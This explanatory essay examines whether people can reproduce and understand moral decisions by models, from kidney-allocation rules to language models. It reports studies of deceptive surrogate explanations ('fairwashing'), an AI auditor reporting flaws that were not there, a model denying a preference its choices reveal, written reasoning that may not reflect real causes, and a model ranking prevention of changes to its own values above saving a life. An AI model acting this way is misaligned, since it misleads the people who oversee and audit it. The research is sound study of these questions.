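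LaundryML then removes conditions from the search one at a time to produce further lists, and the company can choose the one it prefers. Aïvodji and colleagues tested it on data about income and criminal reoffending. They found lists that were considerably less unfair than the opaque models and still had high fidelity.

Testing the rules on new people may not expose a misleading copy. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading copies also matched the model's decisions about people outside the original group. Some also made other opaque models look fair. They propose measuring the risk by how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity copies. If the fairest and least fair of these copies differ greatly, the one a company chooses to show is little evidence about the model.

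Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such copies deceive experts. They wrote a bail model that used race and gender, with rules simple enough for people to read and judge directly. They then generated a copy that left out race and gender and included features experts expect, such as previous jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this copy than when they saw the model's real rules.

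Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a copy can mislead with perfect fidelity, since other features may allow it to reconstruct the forbidden one, as the liver reading does for drinking. For imperfect copies, they give a condition under which a misleading copy must exist:

$$e+2d+a\le t.$$

Here $e$ is the error of the best copy of any kind, and $d$ is how often the original disagrees with the best model that doesn't use the forbidden features. Describing that model without those features may add further error, $a$, and $t$ is the largest error that users will accept. If $e$ is 2%, $d$ is 3% and $a$ is 1%, the total is 9%, so users who accept copies with 90% fidelity can be misled.

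The disagreement $d$ counts twice because the misleading copy describes the replacement model. The best copy of the original disagrees with the replacement in at most $e+d$ of cases, so the best copy of the replacement disagrees with it no more often than that. Leaving out the forbidden features adds $a$, and comparing the result with the original instead of the replacement adds $d$ again.

Even if the experts had worked through the misleading rules without a mistake, they would have learned what the copy predicts, but not whether the original uses race. To check that, they would have had to change a defendant's race and see whether the original's output changed.

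### Can an auditor find a flaw by asking questions?

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor could find hidden flaws in a model by querying it. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using data from a trial with 19,435 patients. They then made three flawed versions of each, 24 in total. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited every model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It could enter data for made-up patients and see the predictions, but it couldn't look inside the models.

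Each flawed model either predicted too little risk for a subgroup of patients defined by two or three conditions, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. Most of the flaws were large. For example, a patient in an affected subgroup whose predicted risk should have been 50% got a prediction of about 27%.

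| Planted flaw | Runs in which the language model found it |
|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | 24 of 24 |
| Effect of a risk factor reversed | 21 of 24 |
| Sudden jump in risk | 24 of 24 |

All three failures concerned the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was their smallest reversal. A program they wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

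The language model also wrote a copy of each model it audited. These copies accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the original models' predictions and had a median of 128 terms. A human analyst fitted simpler copies, which had 42 terms and accounted for 95.9%. At ten seconds a term, a person would need about 21 minutes to work through a typical longer copy and 7 minutes for a simpler one. Liu and Yang say that a clinician could not take in the longer copies at a glance.

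The high scores are little evidence of whether a copy includes the flaw. The analyst's copies had no terms that could exactly express most of the subgroups or the sudden jumps. Yet for the logistic regressions, whose unflawed versions they could match almost perfectly, every copy accounted for at least 96.8% of the variation. The language model reported the flaws in a separate list, and nobody tested whether a person could spot them by reading the copies.

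That list also contained many other reported problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, though 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The language model reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unflawed models. When it found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first.

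The instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how well the auditor would find a flaw it wasn't told to look for. A hospital that suspects a drinking deduction can test for it with a few queries. Finding a consideration that nobody has thought of is much harder, and the 97% copy doesn't indicate that one exists.

### Can a copy be wrong and still be useful?

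Cynthia Rudin, who argues that hospitals should use simple models in the first place, also objects to copies. If a copy always gave the same answer as the original, the hospital could use the copy instead. So if the hospital has any reason to keep the original, the copy must be wrong somewhere. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes Rudin's claim that such explanations "must be wrong".

Exact copies of tree ensembles are an exception. The objection is also incomplete, because the copy that uses liver readings was never wrong about any patient in the hospital's files and still showed the wrong reason.

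In *Understanding idealization and explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher defends imperfect copies against the objection that they only rationalise a model's decisions. He replies that they work much like idealised models in science, which misrepresent something on purpose. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space, but students who learn it understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Fleisher points out that philosophers who study understanding generally agree that idealised models can provide a great deal of it. Sullivan likewise notes that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, and she tries to separate idealisation from deception.

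The comparison works for some omissions. If the kidney model settles exact ties by the order of patients in the file, a copy that ignores ties is a useful idealisation for an ethics board that wants a broad view of the policy. The board loses almost nothing, and the engineer can warn it that the copy doesn't cover ties.

But a physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows what it leaves out and roughly when it fails, whereas nobody told the ethics board that the copy leaves out the drinking deduction. The copy also fails for the patients who have most reason to complain. The same omission could be harmless if the board only wanted to forecast how many kidneys would go to patients over 60. So an idealisation can be acceptable for one question and seriously misleading for another, and the board can't tell from 97% fidelity which questions the copy can be used to answer.

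*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a position between Rudin's and Fleisher's. It accepts that copies can give people a weak form of "objectual" understanding, roughly a grasp of a subject as a whole, but denies that they can explain how things actually work. In the hospital case, the copy would give the board a rough picture of the policy but couldn't by itself show Anna why she lost.

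### Properties of the whole set of decisions

People who examine a copy one case at a time may not learn everything they need to know, even if the copy is faithful to the original's reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) treat trust in a model as the belief that it will keep to a particular "contract", such as not discriminating by race. They recommend testing whether people can predict a model's outputs, but warn that relying on this test alone is dangerous. The test works case by case, so it can't show whether a model protects privacy or has some property that appears only over a large sample of its decisions.

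Suppose the hospital promises patients from the north and south of the country equal chances, but the model chooses the northern patient in 55% of north-south pairs. Someone who correctly works through 20 of these pairs should expect about 11 northern winners instead of 10, a difference too small to raise suspicion. They would have to work through nearly 400 pairs to get the margin of error down to five percentage points. A computer could run the model on thousands of pairs and count the winners without anyone following any of the decisions.

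Jacovi and colleagues also propose a way to test whether trust is warranted, meaning that the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The hospital could remove the drinking deduction from the original model and ask the ethics board to assess the new version. The engineer's copy never contained the deduction, so it would be the same for both versions. If the board relied only on the copy, it would trust both versions equally, although only one penalises patients who drink.

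## Can the test be applied to large language models?

Nobody can work through a large language model's computation by hand, since a single token would take a person thousands of years. Anyone who wants to reproduce the model's moral decisions has to use something shorter, such as a formula fitted to its choices, a page of principles, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

It is also less clear what a person would have to reproduce. The kidney rule gives the same answer every time, but a language model usually calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the answer that saves more lives in the trolley problem 30.3% of the time, and another 13.7% of its replies counted as neither yes nor no. That leaves at most 56% for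 the opposite answer, so even someone who knew these probabilities could correctly predict no more than 56% of individual replies. Nine days later, the same model with the same prompt gave the answer that saves more lives only 14% of the time, perhaps because OpenAI had changed how it runs the model. A fair test therefore has to fix the wording and the date, and ask people to predict the model's most common answer instead of a single reply.

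### A number for every outcome

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted such functions to 23 language models. They collected 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them to the models two at a time. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders.

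Because the answers vary, the formula treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model chooses outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ has a mean of 1.2, $y$ has a mean of 0.6 and both have a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 0.6 and the model should choose $x$ about 73% of the time. A program looks for the means and variances that best match the recorded answers. It then asks about further pairs, mostly ones whose means are close or whose outcomes have come up rarely, and fits the numbers again.

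A person can name the more likely choice by looking up two means and seeing which is larger. The 500 means cover 124,750 possible pairs, so the table is far shorter than a list of the model's answers. It easily passes the test of step-by-step simulation but fails the test of simulation after study, because hardly anyone could memorise 500 numbers. It also has no entry for an outcome that nobody asked the model about. Adding one would require new questions and a new fit, whereas the kidney rule works for a patient who joins the list tomorrow.

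Mazeika and colleagues found that the formula predicts the choices of larger models better. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. The formula correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and no model scored below 88.9% on any set. In three of the sets, the outcomes were numbers of people or animals saved, so someone who always guessed the larger number might also have done well. The fourth set consisted of political policies, which offer no such shortcut, and the average was still 92.1%.

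The method assumes that all outcomes fit on a single scale, so it can't reproduce cycles like the one the kidney rule creates among Anna, Boris and Clara. Such cycles seem rare in practice. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that they occur in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

### From rankings to exchange rates

The most widely discussed results of *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, they fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities of the same good:

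$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

They then find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. Suppose that the curves for two countries have the same slope $a=0.25$ and that $b$ is 0.5 higher for the first. One life in the first country then has the same utility as $e^{0.5/0.25}$, or about 7.4, lives in the second. If the gap in $b$ were 0.4, the exchange rate would be about 5.0. The fitted utilities run from roughly −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.1 would rarely change which outcome ranks higher, but here it lowers the exchange rate by a third.

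A person could therefore use the table to predict many of the model's choices correctly and still be badly wrong about how many lives it would trade for one. The wording of the options adds to the difficulty, because an option in which ten people in one country recover from an illness doesn't mention what happens to the people in the other option. The model may be comparing two pieces of good news rather than deciding whom to let die.

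### The same choice in a different setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depend on the form of the question. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put long software logs in front of the question. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated.

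Order did matter when the model had no clear preference. In such pairs, GPT-4o often answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when they have to choose, and averaging over both orders made the formula fit better. Averaging is a sensible way to measure preferences, but it removes information that a person needs to reproduce an answer. The table gives such a pair 50–50 odds, but someone who knew about the habit could predict nearly every reply. If a hospital always entered the older patient first, the model's habit would decide close cases by age.

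Rewording a question can also change its meaning. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which concerns choices with no moral content, reports that asking the model which of two names it "would put first" made it choose overwhelmingly by alphabetical order.

People usually ask a language model to write something, though, and it makes choices along the way rather than in answer to a bare question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also without a writing task. They used 50 outcomes, asked about every pair 20 times in each setting and fitted a separate table for each setting.

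The overall order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 60.8% of outcomes moved by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. Outcomes about human life were among the least stable. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation for these outcomes fell to 0.42 between two settings. Some of this is less alarming because when a model's utilities for lives in seven regions are almost equal, very small changes will reorder them. Other changes are harder to dismiss. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, preventing a change to an AI's own values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. This happened for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings.

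Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They define the rate as the ratio of two utilities, which is not a number of lives if utility grows with the logarithm of the number saved. The factor of 2.47 compares the largest of five ratios with the smallest, which exaggerates the typical change. The average factor between two settings was 1.55.

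Random variation and rephrasing can't account for all of this. In a related experiment on how models rank countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's answers differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between writing tasks, 10% between paraphrases and 5% between levels of randomness. A person could handle this by using a different table for each task, but someone would have to fit all the tables first. None of the five settings was medical, so it is unclear which table, if any, would apply to a model that advises a transplant team.

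The tables also predict less accurately when the model answers in its own words. Mazeika and colleagues asked models, for example, which painting they would save from a fire if they could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance, since these questions offer more than two options, but far below the accuracy on "A" or "B" questions.

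Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted preferences influence how well a model works. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could recognize better work. This doesn't make the table any worse at predicting choices, but a person who assumed that the numbers represent the model's goals and used them to predict its other behavior would often be mistaken.

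### A page of principles

A person could more easily remember a few sentences than 500 numbers. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges possible answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses the process by starting with recorded judgements and looking for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to the same judgements. In symbols, it looks for

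$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\;p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n,$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original preferences, $p_M(c)$ for those that a language model $M$ gives when it follows the constitution $c$, and $n$ is the maximum length. Agreement is the percentage of preferences that match.

1. A language model reads pairs of options with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that might explain the preferences.
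2. A second program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The procedure keeps one principle from each group.
4. It tests how well the remaining principles reproduce the original preferences.
5. It keeps those that do well, and these form the constitution.

Researchers can use the method to find what a set of human preferences has in common, but an engineer could also apply it to a language model's choices. Suppose it returned two principles for the kidney model, "prefer the patient who would gain more years" and "prefer the patient who has waited longer". Anna would gain more years and Boris has waited longer, so a person with only these principles can't tell who gets the kidney. The language model that does the rebuilding will still choose a patient, drawing on whatever it learned in training.

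A high agreement score depends on both the constitution and the language model reading it. If the model rebuilds 85% of the preferences with the constitution and 75% with a blank page, the constitution accounts for only ten points. If the same model made the original choices, it might rebuild nearly all of them from a blank page. The engineer can measure this effect by using a blank page as a control. To find out whether the constitution makes the policy simulatable, the engineer would also have to give it to people and count how many of the model's choices they can derive from it.

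GenEth's clauses avoid this problem because they set minimum scores. Sentences like the two above are shorter because they leave out how much each consideration counts.

### The documents that developers publish

Some developers write the principles themselves. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. These texts describe how the company wants its models to behave. They are not copies in the earlier sense, because nobody fitted them to the models' answers. A person who tries to derive a model's verdict from such a text can fail because the text doesn't settle the case or because the model doesn't follow it.

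*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a search for cases of both kinds. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must put one value ahead of another, and compared the responses of twelve leading models. They found principles that contradict each other, principles too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones, and ambiguous wording. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specifications were 5 to 13 times as common.

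Suppose that Anna asks a hospital's AI assistant why she didn't get the kidney. Boris got it because he had waited longer, but the hospital has told the assistant not to discuss other patients. If the text the assistant is supposed to follow requires both honesty and confidentiality without ranking them, the assistant may explain the decision in general terms, refuse to answer, or reveal how long Boris had waited. If two models that are supposed to follow this text respond differently, either the text permits both responses or at least one model hasn't followed it. In both cases, a person who has only the text can't predict both responses.

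Disagreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence, since they are supposed to follow different texts. Agreement doesn't prove that a text settles the matter either, because two models might agree about Anna's question as a result of learning from the same web pages. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

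The scenarios were built to make values conflict, so the results don't show how often a published text fails to settle an ordinary request. But the decisions people most want to check are usually conflicts of this kind. In these cases, a person can often use the text to rule out some responses but not to predict which of the remaining ones the model will give.

### Is written reasoning a procedure?

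Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it often looks like the worked calculation that the test requires. A model might write that Anna leads by three years, that this is a small difference, and that Boris should get the kidney because he has waited longer. Anyone can follow these sentences, but they don't show the billions of multiplications the model performs to produce each word.

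The reader also gets the reasoning only after the model has run, so someone who faces a new pair of patients has nothing to follow until then. In Lipton's test, the person works out the output from the input, but here the model has already done so and the person checks whether the written reasoning is coherent.

To make this a proper test, one could cut off the reasoning before the model commits to an answer and ask people to predict the verdict. If they can, the reasoning at least points towards it. The right place to cut depends on the task. Trhlik and colleagues found that models writing a news article committed to one option around the middle of their reasoning, while those writing a video script did so in the final third.

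The reasoning a model gives may not have produced its verdict. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five leading models, both with extended reasoning on and with it off or at its lowest setting. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose a label for the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarian or deontological. The table compares each model's most common answers in the two modes.

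| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Ethical label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Each model reached the same verdict with and without extended reasoning in at least 91% of scenarios, so most verdicts did not require it. The reasoning might still have played a part when it was switched on, just as a person can work out an answer they would also have guessed. Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, so its 1% is little evidence about longer reasoning.

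The labels changed more often than the verdicts in all five models. Madur takes this to mean that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the decision. However, each model answered every question three times, and even within one mode the label varied between repetitions in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Much of the change between modes could be the same kind of variation. The verdicts also varied between repetitions, in up to 7 scenarios, so the smaller verdict changes between modes may be noise too.

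The effect of reasoning was clearer in difficult cases. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios without extended reasoning. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed without it and 6.7 agreed with it. The improvement isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. If it is real, reasoning affects the verdict mainly in contested cases, where a reader would most like to rely on it.

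The prompt also asked for the verdict first, then two or three sentences of reasons. Language models write from beginning to end, so if a model followed that order, those sentences can't have caused the verdict. They may describe its causes correctly, but a reader can't tell from the sentences whether they do. In a rough check, Madur also searched the extended reasoning for words typical of each ethical theory and found that these words did not uniformly support the labels the models had chosen.

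An engineer can test the reasoning more directly by changing the case and checking whether the reasoning reflects the change. Suppose they add a drinking record to Anna's file, and the model's usual choice switches from Anna to Boris. If the reasoning then mentions only waiting time, it has left out the fact that changed the choice. They can also edit the reasoning, for instance by swapping the two waiting times, and let the model continue. If it still chooses Boris, the sentence about waiting time probably did not decide the case.

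Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal state. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity of 14 models while they read about violations of fairness, loyalty and other moral concerns. For each concern, they took the average activity for scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios. Adding the resulting pattern to a model's activity while it was working shifted its moral judgements predictably. An engineer could strengthen the pattern for fairness until a verdict changes, then see whether the model's written reasons start to mention fairness. This would help to check the reasoning, but no person could use the pattern to work out a verdict, because it consists of thousands of numbers that act on billions of others.

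### Predicting answers from the model's explanation

Even if an explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, it may help people predict other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a test of this, called "counterfactual simulatability", for explanations in ordinary language. A person reads a question with the model's answer and explanation, then either infers how the model would answer an altered question or says that the explanation doesn't allow them to tell. The test measures precision, which is how often the inferences match the model's real answers, and generality, which is how far the explanation applies beyond the original question.

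An explanation can make people's predictions more precise but let them make fewer. Suppose a model gives Boris the kidney and explains that "he has waited four years longer, and Anna would gain only three more years". A person can infer that Boris would still win if he had waited even longer. They can't infer what would happen if Anna's lead rose to six years, because the explanation doesn't include the lead she would need to win. Out of 40 altered pairs, they might feel able to answer 10 and get 9 right. If the model had explained that "waiting time matters most", they might answer 30 and get 21 right. The first explanation has a precision of 90% and the second 70%, but the second gives them more than twice as many correct predictions. A patient's lawyer with one disputed case might prefer the more precise explanation, while an ethics board that wants an overview might prefer the one that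 covers more cases.

Allowing people to say that they can't tell is better than forcing a choice, because it helps separate what they learned from the explanation from what they guessed. Some guesses remain, since a person who would have chosen Boris anyway may think the explanation implies Boris when it implies nothing. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* predates today's reasoning models, but researchers still use the same approach. The protocol in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* deals with guessing as Hase and Bansal did, by collecting one prediction before people see the explanation and another after.

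The tester should ask the model the altered question in a fresh conversation. Otherwise the model's earlier explanation is still in the context, and the model may give an answer that matches it, which would make the explanation look more informative than it was.

People who rely on a model's general statements of principle can do badly on such a test. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model whose fitted utilities put lives in one country far above those in another may output a denial when asked directly about this preference. A person who believed the denial would predict that nationality doesn't affect the model's choices, and would get many of its choices between countries wrong.

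## Does being able to reproduce moral decisions amount to understanding them?

A hospital clerk could apply the kidney rule correctly for years without knowing why a five-year difference in expected gain should outweigh a longer wait. Whether the clerk understands the decisions depends on what understanding involves. A famous thought experiment about computers describes a person in almost the same position.

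### A clerk who can't read the files

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it apart from Japanese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he is given others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is a story, that another contains questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers.

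Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The right answer to whether the man ate the hamburger is no, although the story doesn't mention it. With good enough rules, Searle would give this answer in Chinese as reliably as a native speaker, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about food.

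Searle wanted to refute the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands stories, and people still argue about whether he did. Only one step of his argument matters for the simulatability test: "a human will be able to follow the formal principles without understanding anything". Suppose the Chinese writing consists of two patients' files and the rules are the kidney rule, rewritten to refer only to shapes. The clerk hands back the symbol for Boris. He has simulated the policy without a mistake, but he doesn't know that there is a kidney or that Anna won't get it.

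Real experiments can come close to this. The inputs to Slack and colleagues' models were just letters. Participants who got the right output showed that they could run the models, but there was nothing for them to understand about the people or things being classified.

The best-known answer to Searle is the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even though the clerk doesn't. The system includes the clerk, the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended a version of this reply in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He calls the person Mr. Hyde and the process the person carries out Dr. Jekyll. He writes that everyone will agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions.

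As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, the systems reply is that Searle draws attention to the wrong agent. That may be a fair complaint in a debate about whether computers can think, but the hospital wants its ethics board members to understand the kidney policy so that they can object to it. A board member who works through the rule is in the clerk's position. If only the combination of her, the rule book and her calculator understands the policy, she still can't tell Anna's family whether the decision was fair. McCarthy's reply also leaves her without that understanding, because she is in Hyde's position in his analogy.

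Searle responded by having the clerk memorise the rules and symbols and do everything in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word. This clerk would pass the test of simulation after study, so passing that test doesn't guarantee understanding either.

In practice, simulation from memory is better evidence of understanding than Searle's story suggests, because real people can't memorise a huge book of meaningless symbols. Someone who can reproduce a long procedure on blank paper has probably seen how its parts fit together. But anyone could memorise a rule as short as the two-clause kidney rule in a language they don't speak, so simulation from memory is the weakest evidence of understanding for the policies that are easiest to simulate.

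### Six things a person who understands can do

Unlike Searle's clerk, a board member who reads the kidney rule in plain English knows what a patient is and what it means to wait. The philosopher Alison Hills would require more for moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she distinguishes understanding why something is right or wrong from knowing why. A student whose teacher has told them that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing can know why it is wrong. To understand why, they must also be able to use that reason in several ways.

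Hills lists six abilities. The table applies them to the decision to give Boris the kidney, which was made because Anna leads by less than five years and Boris has waited longer. It marks which abilities a person must use to succeed at each kind of reproduction.

| Ability | Step by step, rules at hand | After study, on blank paper | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the decision | yes | yes | no |
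| Explain the decision in one's own words | no | no | no |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | yes | yes | no |
| Draw the right conclusion from the reason in a similar case | yes, if the test includes one | yes, if the test includes one | no |
| Give the right reason when told the conclusion | no | no | no |
| Do the same in a similar case | no | no | no |

A person who simulates the rule has to follow a procedure someone else wrote and draw a conclusion from the facts. If the test also includes the version in which Anna would gain 17 years, the person has to notice that the reason for choosing Boris no longer holds. But they could predict the decision correctly without using that reason, by relying on any pattern they have noticed.

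None of the three tasks requires her to explain anything. This matters little for the kidney rule, because she can find the reason by checking which clause applied. But with a sum of 22 weights, she might get the total right but still be unable to say what decided the case, because so many terms contributed.

A hospital could easily test the missing abilities. It could tell her that Anna, with an expected gain of 17 years, gets the kidney ahead of Boris, and ask why. The answer "She leads by six years, and five is enough" is correct. "She gains more, and Boris hasn't waited long enough to make up for it" sounds just as sensible but is wrong, because waiting time doesn't count once the lead reaches five years. Someone who believed this would wrongly expect Boris to get the kidney if he had waited twenty years.

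Even with all six abilities, she might understand only the rule, whereas Hills's account concerns moral claims, such as the claim that Boris *ought* to get the kidney. Suppose the hospital chose a five-year threshold because doctors' estimates of expected gain are often wrong by about that much, so a smaller lead may not be real. If a new blood test made the estimates accurate to within a year, anyone who understood this reason would conclude that the threshold should be lowered. Someone who could only apply the rule would still give the kidney to Boris, even though Anna's three-year lead was now reliable.

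### What the model does, why it does it, and whether it is right

People can understand at least three things about a model's moral decision. They can understand what the model does (which patient it selects in this case and in others), why it does so (which facts and steps produce the choice), and whether the choice is right. Reproduction mostly tests whether people understand what the model does. People who work from a copy may be wrong about why the original chooses as it does, like the ethics board that never heard of the drinking deduction.

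Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, explain the difference between the last two questions using philosophy's distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which justify the act. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because he knows the service will test it, and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. We know exactly why John did it, and we also know he shouldn't have, because he put other people at risk.

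Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. A patient could easily simulate this rule and know exactly why he didn't get an organ, but the reason would still be bad. They conclude that understanding a model isn't enough reason to trust it.

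That is correct, but the example also supports the case for simulatable rules. Although reproducing a decision can't show that a policy is right, it can show a person the part that is wrong. Readers distrust this rule because they can see the clause about red cars. In an opaque model, the penalty might change so few decisions that nobody would think to look for it.

On other accounts, moral understanding is even further from what the test can measure. Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list can't explain why first-hand experience matters. Someone who has spent six years on dialysis may understand something about Boris's claim that a person who sees only the number 6 does not. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, holds that the grasp involved is knowledge based on moral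 appreciation, which he connects with the moral virtues. A callous clerk can subtract 11 from 14 as well as a kind one, so getting the right answer doesn't show moral appreciation.

*Idealization in Moral Understanding* (2025), however, argues that people's moral understanding deepens as they grasp more of the reasons for and against an act, but that a deep understanding can make it harder to do the right thing. A doctor who appreciates every reason on both sides may hesitate while the kidney is on ice. The two-clause rule might serve this doctor well because it omits most of those reasons, but the ethics board deciding whether to adopt the rule needs them.

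### Seeing the consequences without the calculation

People can also understand a procedure that they have never carried out. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure before she works out by how much.

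By this standard, a person understands the kidney rule if she can see that:

- If a new drug gave every patient three more years, no decision would change, because the rule compares differences.
- If the drug doubled everyone's expected gain instead, the differences would double too, and waiting time would decide fewer cases.
- If the hospital raised the threshold from five years to ten, waiting time would decide more cases.

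She can see all of this without working out who wins any of the pairs. A clerk who has processed a thousand pairs may not be able to answer any of these questions, because the work never required answering them.

In *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, Morita (2024) counts both de Regt and Hills among the philosophers who deny that understanding why something happens is just a matter of knowing facts. Morita suggests judging whether people know something by how they came to believe it, but whether they understand it by what they achieve. If so, a good test would measure only what the board can now do, regardless of whether it learned about the kidney policy by running the rule, studying a graph or talking to the engineer.

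Under De Regt's criterion, people can also partly understand models too large to simulate. Nobody can step through thousands of simulated games in reasonable time, but someone who knows how Monte Carlo tree search works can tell that with too few playouts it may overlook a trap that depends on a single unlikely move. Someone who knows that GPT-4o often answers "A" when it has no clear preference between two outcomes can likewise expect the order of the options to matter most in close cases. This kind of knowledge may be all the understanding people can get of a language model.

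Knowing a model's characteristic consequences would be of limited use to Boris's lawyer, who needs to know about one decision. People can also be mistaken about what those consequences are. Probably few people who read the kidney rule would foresee that it can rank Anna, Boris and Clara in a circle. A hospital that relies on the board's understanding of the policy should therefore have members write down what they expect, then run the model on a few thousand pairs and compare the results with their predictions. De Regt doesn't require the scientist to do the exact calculation, but the computer can do it.

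### Trust without understanding

Perhaps people don't need to understand the model at all. Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model they don't understand as long as it is reliable and justifiable. To be justifiable, it needs an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. They point out that nobody fully knows how paracetamol relieves pain, yet people have trusted it for decades. People trust it more because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve medicines than because they know how it works.

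The comparison is weaker for moral decisions. Researchers testing a painkiller can ask patients whether the pain has gone, but they cannot run a trial to find out whether Boris ought to have had the kidney. Researchers could count how often a model agrees with the public, but Babic and colleagues themselves reject this as a measure of what is right, criticise the Moral Machine for using it, and note that slavery would be wrong however many people supported it. People therefore have to establish the model's moral reliability by arguing about its decisions, which is harder if nobody can predict what it will decide next.

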